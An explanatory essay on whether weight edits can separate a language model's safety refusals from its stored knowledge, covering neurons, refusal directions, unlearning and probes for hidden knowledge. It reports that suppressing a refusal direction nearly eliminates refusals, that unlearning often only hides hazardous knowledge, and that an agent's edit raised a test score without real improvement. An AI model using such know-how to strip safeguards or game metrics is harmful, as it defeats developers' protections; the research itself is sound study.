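# Whether weight edits can separate refusal from stored knowledge in language models

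## Weights, neurons and refusal: the background

A language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, which are learned numbers that each set how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. Chat assistants are language models given extra training, part of which teaches them to refuse. A model may decline because the request counts as harmful or disallowed (a safety refusal) or because it lacks, or seems to lack, the answer (an ignorance refusal). *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats both as a shared commitment to decline, which then takes a different form for each type.

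When a language model refuses a question for safety reasons, its weights often still contain the answer. For example, a model that declines a question about a toxin may well have trained on several textbooks that answer it. The weights are numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can change them. Can such an edit change the refusal without affecting the stored knowledge? And can an edit remove the knowledge rather than add another refusal?

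### From text to answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list twice, each time by computing a correction and adding it. First an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token by comparing the final token's list with that candidate's stored vector. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

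Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model for mathematics, has 28 layers, and its residual stream holds 1,536 numbers per token (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, *Scalpel and Brush*, 2026). About three quarters of its 1.54 billion weights are in the feed-forward blocks.

The model's answer comes only from the state at the last position (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). What the model has computed about earlier text can affect the answer only if attention carries it to later positions. Information can therefore be present in the residual stream without showing up in what the model writes.

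### One neuron in numbers

The feed-forward blocks consist of neurons, 8,960 per layer in the small mathematics model. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed the usual way of thinking about them in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), where the whole block fits in one line:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the residual stream for one token. Each row of K holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching row of V holds its output vector. The function f sets negative numbers to zero, or close to it. Each neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron switches on, and the sum is its activation. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) still describes neurons in these terms.

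Suppose a toy stream has three numbers. The first is high when the text is about France, the second feeds the score of the token "Sorry", and the third feeds the score of the token "Paris". Someone has asked for the capital of France, and the stream at the last position is (2, 1, 0). The neuron's input weights are (1, 0.5, −1), so its sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = 2.5. Because the sum is positive, the activation is also 2.5. The neuron multiplies its output vector, (0, 1, 2), by the activation and adds the result, (0, 2.5, 5), to the stream, which becomes (2, 3.5, 5). "Paris" now scores 5 and "Sorry" scores 3.5. If these are the only two candidates, the softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 82%.

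Now change a single weight, in either of two ways.

| Version of the neuron | What it adds | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Sorry" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 2.5, 5) | 5 | 3.5 | 82% |
| Third output weight cut from 2 to 0.5 | (0, 2.5, 1.25) | 1.25 | 3.5 | 10% |
| Second output weight raised from 1 to 3 | (0, 7.5, 5) | 5 | 8.5 | 3% |

Both edits make the model apologize instead of answering. The first reduces the number that stands for Paris to a quarter of its old value. The second leaves that number unchanged but raises the apology's score above it. The printed output alone doesn't show which edit was made. On a text unrelated to France, such as one with a stream of (−1, 1, 0), the neuron's sum is −0.5, so the neuron stays off and neither edit has any effect.

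In most current models, however, a neuron's activation is the product of two sums, only one of which passes through f, so the activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found such a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It adds the token "John" both when the topic is a password-cracking tool named John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Editing that neuron's output vector to change the first fact would also affect the second. However, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts *at once* in only about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

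How many neurons matter for any one token is in dispute. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. By design, that model already uses only some of its neurons on each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and got a less clear-cut result. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. For anyone hoping to edit one behaviour without affecting others, the number probably matters more than the share.

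### Why people expected refusal and knowledge to come apart

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In this stage, the model imitates example dialogues, learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers, and often goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with requests the model should decline.

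The Allen Institute for AI publishes the whole training process for its open models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. For the larger model, these early stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. Refusal data is a small part of post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reused the Olmo 3 set of example dialogues and counted 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations, or about 7%.

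Language models learn most facts early in pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked an earlier Olmo model across its saved checkpoints and found that recall of facts levelled off quickly in English and many other languages. How often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. Research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that after pretraining, models pick up new facts slowly, sometimes start to make things up as a result, and may mainly be learning to extract what they had already stored.

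The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues named in 2023, holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it a format and a style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this measurable by using the length of the shortest program that gets strong performance from a given model on a given task. With a pretrained model, that program could be megabytes or even gigabytes long. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, the model already had the ability after pretraining, and post-training made it easier to use.

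The most direct evidence on refusal comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2025), who compared models before and after post-training in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. To find where a model stores a fact, they ran it on a true statement about a city and its country, then on a false one. They copied the internal state at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the internal state affects the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, these locations barely moved, and the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. However, the maps are coarse, and they show where a fact has its effect, not whether the fact itself is intact.

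Du and colleagues found that post-training changed the refusal direction but left the truth direction nearly the same. A direction is a vector in the space of a model's activations whose strength tracks some feature. One common way to find one is to average the activations over one set of inputs (true statements, for example) and subtract their average over a contrasting set. The model's behaviour changed along with its refusal direction. Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts before post-training and 98% after. Suppressing the post-trained model's own refusal direction while it ran cut that 98% to 1%, but suppressing the direction from the earlier model instead cut it only to 95%.

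So knowledge stays put and refusal is new. It is easy to see why people hoped to peel one off the other.

Pretraining and post-training do not cleanly divide knowledge from behaviour. The 21% refusal rate means that some refusal predates safety training. Du and colleagues found that internal states from the post-trained model often failed to work when copied back into the pretrained one, which suggests that post-training builds some new representations of knowledge. Pretraining also shapes behaviour. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to one model's pretraining text. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, that model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model without those documents. The effects of post-training are not confined to the final layers either.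 Laubrock studied how models judge whether a text is human or AI-written, and found that the weights behind one change from post-training were in the early layers of two models.

Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, after pretraining has given them most of their knowledge. This order makes it plausible that weight edits can separate the two. But post-training adjusts the same matrices as pretraining, so refusal and knowledge can depend on the same weights even when they were learned months apart. Only experiments on the weights can settle whether they are separable.

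### Kinds of weight edit

A weight edit is a direct, lasting change to chosen weights. Koltcov and colleagues write every such edit as W → W + Δ, where W is a matrix of weights and Δ is the change added to it. Different kinds of edit restrict Δ in different ways.

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and it may adjust every weight in the model slightly. In a low-rank change, Δ is restricted to the product of two thin matrices. One feed-forward output matrix in the small mathematics model has 1,536 × 8,960 entries, about 13.8 million, but a rank-8 change to it takes only about 84,000 numbers to specify. The fact-editing method ROME replaces a single fact with a rank-one change, the narrowest kind. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Pruning one whole neuron in the mathematics model zeroes 4,608 weights, and pruning the toy neuron above would leave "Sorry" ahead of "Paris" by 1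 to 0.

Researchers can also change a trained model's behaviour by doing arithmetic on its weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite, then subtracting the second set of weight changes from the first. Adding the difference to the model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

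Unlike a weight edit, steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the steering stops. A change of prompt is temporary in the same way. Steering and weight editing are closely related, though, because a neuron's output vector is in effect a steering vector that the model adds whenever the neuron is on. Editing that vector therefore acts like steering that applies only in certain contexts.

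Very small edits can have large effects. Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent edit the mathematics model to raise its BLEU score, which measures how closely an answer's notation matches a reference answer. By changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, the agent raised the score on second-order differential equations by 24–32%. The edited model had adopted the notation of the reference answers but solved no more equations than before, so judging an edit by a test score alone can be misleading.

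### The question in two forms

In its first form, the question is whether an edit can change a model's refusals without changing its knowledge. The edited model should decline more often or less often, but still be able to answer whatever it could answer before.

The second form of the question is whether an edit can delete knowledge. Researchers call the attempt unlearning. The result is removal if nobody can recover the knowledge without teaching it to the model again, and suppression if the knowledge is still in the model but no longer appears in its output. The second row of edits in the toy table is a small example of suppression, since the "Paris" score stayed at 5 throughout.

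The answer to the first form of the question determines how much protection refusal training gives once a model's weights are public. If refusal can be removed without damaging the model's knowledge, anyone who removes it has a fully capable model, and a developer who releases the weights can't rely on refusal as a safeguard against that person. If removing it does damage the model's knowledge, refusal gives somewhat more protection. The answer also matters to a developer whose model refuses harmless medical questions and who wants to fix that without making the model worse at medicine.

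The second form matters when a developer claims to have deleted hazardous knowledge from a model, because others may rely on that claim to decide that the weights are safe to publish. That decision is sound only if the developer removed the knowledge, and there is reason to doubt that. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

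## What it means for a model to know something, and how tests measure it

Suppose a language model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, but only 60 after someone edits its weights. The edit may have removed the knowledge needed for 20 of those answers, or the model may now refuse 20 questions it could still answer. If the test counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is 60 in both cases.

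An unchanged score can be just as misleading. Suppose the original model refused ten questions it could have answered. If an edit ended those refusals but also destroyed the model's knowledge of ten other facts, the score would stay at 80 and the model's knowledge would appear intact.

A knowledge test requires answers, so its score always reflects both what a model knows and its willingness to answer. Leaving refusals out of the count distorts the score in a different way. If a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and an edit then makes it decline 30 of the 40 it got wrong, its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from 60% to 86% without it learning any new facts.

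To do better than this, a tester needs some view of what knowledge is, apart from the answers that usually reveal it.

### Five definitions of knowledge

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and worked out what each would mean for a language model. They also surveyed 105 people on short versions of the definitions. About half were philosophers and a third were computer scientists.

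| Definition | When a model knows a fact | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | The fact is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | The fact is true, the model is confident of it, and people can at least partly inspect the grounds for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
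| Knowledge as a primitive (Williamson) | The fact is in the model's store of knowledge, and no further analysis is possible | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | The fact is true, and the model is confident of it only because of a process that aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive knowledge (Austin) | The model probably believes the fact, and is probably right about the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

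Confidence here means that the model gives "Berlin" a higher probability than the other cities that could fill the same gap, since it may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. The survey's wording of true belief also left out the consistency requirement, which may be why so many philosophers disliked it.

That demand is hard to meet. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Under the true-belief definition, then, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under the justified version it does, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals despite laying eggs. It also knows this under the predictive definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" gives the right answer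 nearly every time.

The respondents disagreed even more about whether today's models know anything at all. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. (The survey is from 2024, and some of them may have changed their minds since.)

If knowledge is true belief, a model can know a fact it never states, because confidence doesn't depend on speech. Raising the toy neuron's weight for "Sorry" left "Paris" at 5, so if "Paris" outscored the other capitals before that edit, it still did afterwards. Justification is harder to establish because a silent model offers no explanation, but a researcher might supply one by tracing the belief to a reliable training document. Under the virtue definition, knowledge depends on what caused the belief, which a later refusal can't change.

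Under the primitive definition, whether a model that refuses to answer still has knowledge depends on what counts as its store of knowledge. If the store is whatever the model outputs, a model that answers nothing knows nothing. If the store is a component inside the model, refusing makes no difference, though Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found such a component. Under the predictive definition, the answer depends on how many related questions the model also refuses. A model that won't name the capital of France but can say which river runs through the capital is still using the fact. If it declines every question that depends on the fact, it makes no predictions that would count as knowing it.

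So most of these definitions allow for knowledge behind a refusal. An edit that produces only silence has not, on those definitions, deleted anything.

### Knowing how, and abilities that nobody sees

All five definitions concern knowing *that* something is the case. Fierro and colleagues note that not all knowledge is of this kind. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* from knowing *how* to do something. A person can know that dough needs time to rise and that the oven should be hot, and still bake bad bread.

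Nearly all the tests below measure knowledge of facts ("knowing that"). For many risks, the ability to carry out tasks ("knowing how") matters at least as much, and refusal makes it harder to measure. To test a fact, a tester can compare the probabilities that a model gives to "Paris" and "Lyon" without waiting for it to answer. A long practical task has no such short list of possible answers, so the tester usually has to watch the model do it, which is impossible if the model refuses.

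In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin consider whether a model can have an ability that it never exercises. They give the example of a man called Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He does badly in a dark room, but he still has the ability. Cognitive scientists call the ability his competence and what he does on a given occasion his performance.

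Harding and Sharadin think that machine-learning researchers generally count a model as able to do something if, under some conditions, it reliably does it. They think this definition is too broad. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers.

Their own proposal is that a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model is "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that it aims at the task, which doesn't imply that it has a will. In their simple test for trying, the output should change when something that matters to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but not when the change is irrelevant, such as "what is" becoming "what is the sum of".

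A stock refusal fails this test because it stays the same from one disallowed question to another. It is therefore a non-attempt, and Harding and Sharadin's protocol has evaluators discard non-attempts before judging the ability. They caution that the evidence weakens as fewer attempts remain, and they suggest examining a model's internal states instead when it attempts only a narrow range of questions.

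On this account, refusal training mostly makes a model try less often, without much changing how often it succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin support this by pointing out that such training changes the model little compared with pretraining, that further fine-tuning easily reverses it, and that some prompts get around it. In the related case of a perfect filter on a model's outputs, they compare the model to a person facing a vase in thick bubble wrap, who can't break that vase but still has the general ability to break vases.

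The difficult case is a perfect refuser, a model that no prompt could get to attempt a task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some practically available action that would lead to success. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that performs it. A perfect refuser has no such action, so under this requirement it lacks the ability.

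This matters less once someone has the weights, since that person can do more than write prompts. But Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so an edited model is strictly speaking a different model, and its abilities are only indirect evidence about the original's. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the edit. They argue that if a little fine-tuning brings out an ability, the model probably had it already. The same reasoning applies to direct edits, because changing a few thousand weights can't add a textbook's worth of chemistry to a model.

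### Tests that wait for an answer

The standard early test of factual knowledge gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and counted a correct completion as knowledge. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reviews the problems with this test. A model may get the right answer from words that often occur together or from a bias in the prompt, and there is evidence that recall, shortcuts and guesswork involve different mechanisms inside the model. Rewording the sentence can also change the answer. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes the sentence above with Berlin, but answers Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany".

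When a model answers freely, it may also produce nothing the scorer can use. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 family whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, YES or NO. The model with 8 billion weights scored 84.8%, below the 93.2% of a model half its size. The larger model wrote neither word in 113 of its 1,200 responses. When the researchers restricted its output to those two words, it scored 94.3%. Its free answers had therefore understated its ability by about a tenth, even though these were harmless logic puzzles with nothing to refuse.

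Multiple-choice tests remove most of the ways a model can avoid answering, especially if the tester compares only the probabilities of the option letters. However, random guessing scores 25% on four options, and the letters themselves can cause errors. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the letters B and A, one ordering of the options led the 4-billion-weight model to rank valid conclusions below invalid ones 97% of the time. The model could plainly tell the two apart but had attached its answers to the wrong letters.

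Asking several questions about the same fact helps guard against a lucky or unlucky wording. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but fails to recall. Their benchmark has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

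To test whether a model has *encoded* a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the missing part. The fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded at either task. To test whether the model *knows* the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two ran in the same direction as the passage (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). They asked each question eight times, and the model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. It had to pass all four to count as knowing the fact.

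The strongest of the 13 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, they still failed to recall 11–12%. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

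These failures are more common with obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from obscure ones, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, reverse questions were about as easy as direct ones for four of the models and easier for the other nine, so a model can evidently recognize an answer that it can't recall.

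An edited model may stop answering a question for at least three reasons: it has lost the fact, it has trouble retrieving the fact from a bare question, or it is refusing to give it. Calderon and colleagues' method can distinguish the first two but can't identify the third, because it leaves refusals and other ungradable answers out of its scores and drops a fact entirely if the model never gives a gradable answer about it. These exclusions had little effect in their study, where fewer than 5% of responses were ungradable, but they could remove most of the relevant facts when testing a model edited to refuse.

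A model might pass Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding by working out the missing words from the passage. They tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess and by not letting models reason during the test. They also found that, in models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of facts it had failed to encode. Some facts counted as encoded may still be good guesses, but the difference suggests that the test measures more than guessing.

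### Ranking the answers

Instead of waiting for an answer, a tester can supply a list of candidates and see how the model scores them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in this way. For one question, take every pair made up of one right and one wrong answer. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of those pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

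K = pairs with the right answer on top ÷ all pairs

Suppose a question has 3 right answers (different wordings of the same name, for instance) and 5 plausible wrong ones, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Suppose also that the order from highest to lowest score is right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The first two right answers each score above all 5 wrong ones, and the third scores above 2. The model therefore ranks 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 pairs correctly, and K, the fraction ranked correctly, is 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The full definition averages K over every phrasing of the question, and a model knows a fact perfectly only if K is 1.

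This measure does a lot to separate knowledge from willingness to answer. If the model puts 99% of its probability on an apology and every candidate answer falls to a hundredth of its former probability, their order doesn't change, so K is still 0.8. A refusal distorts K only if it lowers the probability of some answers by a larger factor than others. This is quite possible, since safety training might well penalize the correct answer to a dangerous question more than the wrong ones.

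K depends on where the scores come from. *External* scores use only the probabilities of the model's output tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of the answer itself, the same adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when someone asks it to check. *Internal* scores can use anything the model computes along the way. Theirs came from a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, in this case to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, averaged over those facts,

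K(internal) > K(best external) + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance. If the best external score ranks 9 of the 15 pairs correctly and the probe ranks 12, K is 0.6 outside and 0.8 inside, a relative gap of 33%.

Gekhman and colleagues measured this gap in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the right one if it was missing, and had another language model mark them all. The probe scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

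One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" practically zero. There were two right and four wrong candidates, so eight pairs, and the output probabilities ranked three of them correctly. Asking the model to check each answer raised that to five. The probe got all eight, with "Volvo Buses" at the top, even though the model hadn't produced that name once in 1,000 attempts. (It had produced plain "Volvo".)

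The knowledge shows only in how the probe ranked the candidates. Its highest score was 0.465, so a yes-or-no test with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all of them, including the correct ones.

For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one. Any test based on the model's generated answers would miss this knowledge, even though the model had not refused.

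In one place, this study's external measure also reflects a model's willingness to answer. The prompt for Llama and Mistral allowed the model to reply "None" if it couldn't answer for any reason. The instructions for marking spouse questions count any reply that isn't a person as wrong, so "None" would be counted among the wrong answers. A model inclined to decline would rank it above the correct answer in some pairs, which would lower its score on the external measure. This can't account for the main result, however, because Gemma had the largest gap and its prompt didn't include the "None" option.

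### How hidden is it?

Villuri and colleagues think that most of what passes for hidden knowledge isn't very well hidden. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions, half of which should have been NO. Judged by its answers, it could do nothing. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The score is the probability that a random valid conclusion rates above a random invalid one, so it works like K, but across questions instead of within one.)

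The researchers then measured the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO, without a probe. That difference ranked conclusions by validity at 0.89. The model favoured YES more strongly when the conclusion was valid, but it favoured YES throughout, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Moving the threshold between YES and NO, which means changing a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the largest model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

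A model that always apologizes may resemble one that always answers YES, where a constant preference for one output hides a ranking that is still intact. If so, a very small edit could switch refusal on or off without changing the ranking. Tests on logic puzzles can't show whether refusal works this way.

The misplaced line does not explain the 40% gap, though. K depends only on which of two answers to the same question scores higher, and the misplaced line can't change that because it shifts every answer equally. Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with the model's own check of each answer, which is close to the YES–NO comparison, and the probe still did better. The two studies are consistent if small models often misplace the line on yes-or-no judgments, while recall of obscure facts has a further problem that moving the line would not fix.

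Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may depend on context, and that the right prompt could bring it out. This challenge is fair because Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording for each question to reduce computation. Some of what their probe found might have appeared in the model's outputs if the questions had been worded differently.

### Could the probe have learned the fact itself?

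A probe is a trained classifier. If its training teaches it that Volvo Buses makes the B58, the probe's success is not evidence that the language model knows this.

Gekhman and colleagues addressed this by keeping every test question out of the probe's training set. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no one whose spouse was asked about in training appeared as an answer in the test, or vice versa. The probe is therefore very unlikely to have memorized the test answers during training. It was also linear, so it could only compute a weighted sum of activations, and it did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000.

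The probe may also learn something that only correlates with correctness. If the wrong answers in its training data are implausible, it may learn to detect implausible answers. If they come from questions the model can't answer, it may learn to detect unfamiliar topics. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained the probe on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This left few differences other than correctness for the probe to learn.

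Other studies show why such care is necessary. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers and picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, where chance would give 23. A selector with no access to the activations managed 35, using only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line. Villuri and colleagues found something similar when they let models write their own conclusions. In one model, ten surface features of the text predicted correctness better than a probe did, because the models tended to fail by writing fragments. Even in their yes-or-no task, a probe given the conclusion without the premises scored 0.82, so part of the signal was the conclusion's plausibility. The short names in the study of hidden facts give a probe fewer such clues, which is one reason to take that study more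 seriously.

A probe can also pick up how difficult a question is, but comparing answers within a single question avoids this problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests for it with a probe that separates real citations from invented ones. On a set of difficult cases, that probe scored 0.895, while one trained to recognize difficulty scored 0.530, barely above chance. But when the researchers trained a probe on general true and false statements and applied it to citations, it did no better than one given no labels. A probe's failure on a new kind of material is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

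The most demanding control uses a second language model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They then tried to predict the same thing from a different model's activations. If the second probe does just as well, the first isn't detecting information that only the first model has. Overall, the two did about equally well. However, any two of the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so either was a good proxy for the other. On the factual questions where they differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

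This advantage is modest, and it is in predicting whether a model will be right, not in identifying the right answer. But it appeared in every factual comparison tested, as one would expect if models store somewhat different facts. Activations seem to carry some factual knowledge that outputs don't express, though probes without good controls exaggerate how much.

### Measuring what is left after an edit

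*LUMOS* (2026) measures how much knowledge a model retains, independently of its final output, by averaging the scores that a probe gives to right answers. This average is harder to interpret than K because it leaves out the scores of wrong answers. An edit may also shift the activations enough to make a probe trained before it unreliable. Training a new probe after the edit solves this, provided that the training set excludes the facts being tested.

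Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information can be found in the model, not whether the model can use it. Villuri and colleagues call their own probes correlational.

Relearning speed comes closer to testing whether a model can use stored knowledge. If an edit only hid some knowledge, the model should recover it with a little further training, much faster than a model without that knowledge could learn it. The retraining data must leave out the facts being tested, or the training may teach them again. Researchers mostly use this test on models that have supposedly forgotten something.

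| Measure | What it counts as knowledge | How refusal distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Picking the right option from a short list | A refusal scores as a wrong answer, unless the tester compares only the probabilities of the options |
| Free answer | Producing the right answer unaided | A refusal looks like ignorance. Leaving refusals out inflates the score if the model declines mainly where it would be wrong |
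| Consistency across phrasings and directions | Producing the right answer to every version of the question | If refusals count as wrong, declining one version is enough to make a known fact look unknown |
| Completion of the source passage | Producing the fact at least once in its original context | If the model won't continue the passage, a stored fact looks as if the model never learned it |
| Ranking by output probability | Scoring right answers above wrong ones | No distortion if refusal lowers all answers in proportion. Knowledge looks smaller if refusal lowers the right answers most, or if the refusal itself counts as a wrong answer |
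| Probe on internal states | Activations from which a classifier can rank right answers above wrong ones | The model doesn't have to answer, but refusal may alter the activations, and a careless probe may learn which topics the model refuses |
| Relearning speed | Regaining the knowledge faster than a model that never had it | Retraining may only end a refusal, so a fast recovery can't show whether the edit damaged the knowledge at all |

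## When an edit can change one behaviour and leave another alone: algebra and small networks

Some of what an edit does to a model follows from arithmetic, before anyone runs a test. Take W, the output matrix of a feed-forward block. Each of its columns is one neuron's output vector. Its input, x, is the list of the neurons' activations, and Wx is what the block adds to the residual stream. The simplest change to W is the rank-one edit:

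W → W + uvᵀ

Here u is as long as the residual stream, and v has one number per neuron. The edit adds a multiple of u to each neuron's output vector, and v lists the multiples. For input x, the output becomes

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v·x)

The edit therefore adds u(v·x) to the output, which is the vector u scaled by the number v·x. If x is orthogonal to v, then v·x is zero and the output does not change. So an edit can change a refusal without affecting a fact if v overlaps with the activations behind the refusal and is orthogonal to those behind the fact.

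### A leak in two dimensions

Suppose a block has only two neurons. A harmful request switches on the first neuron alone, so its activations are h = (1, 0). A question about a capital city switches on the second neuron fully and the first one faintly, so its activations are f = (0.2, 1). The output is two scores, one for "Sorry" and one for the model's best answer. The model already refuses the harmful request, but "Sorry" leads by only 1, and a developer wants to raise it by another 4.

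The natural choice is u = (4, 0) and v = (1, 0). On the harmful request, v·h = 1, so "Sorry" gains the full 4 points. On the capital question, v·f = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 1 = 0.2, so "Sorry" gains 0.8. This second gain is an unintended leak that occurs because the two inputs share a neuron.

Whether the leak matters depends on how far the answer was ahead of "Sorry" before the edit. The table shows three questions about capitals that have the same activations in this block but different scores from the rest of the model. The last column shows the opposite edit, which subtracts 4 from the score for "Sorry" on the harmful request instead of adding 4.

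| Question | Answer's lead over "Sorry" | After strengthening refusal | After weakening refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capital the model knows well | 1.5 | 0.7, still answers | 2.3, still answers |
| A capital it barely recalls | 0.5 | −0.3, now refuses | 1.3, still answers |
| A capital it doesn't know | −0.5 | −1.3, still refuses | 0.3, now guesses |

A leak changes the output only if it is larger than the top answer's lead. Leaks therefore affect weakly held facts first, so a test of only famous capitals could miss the damage entirely.

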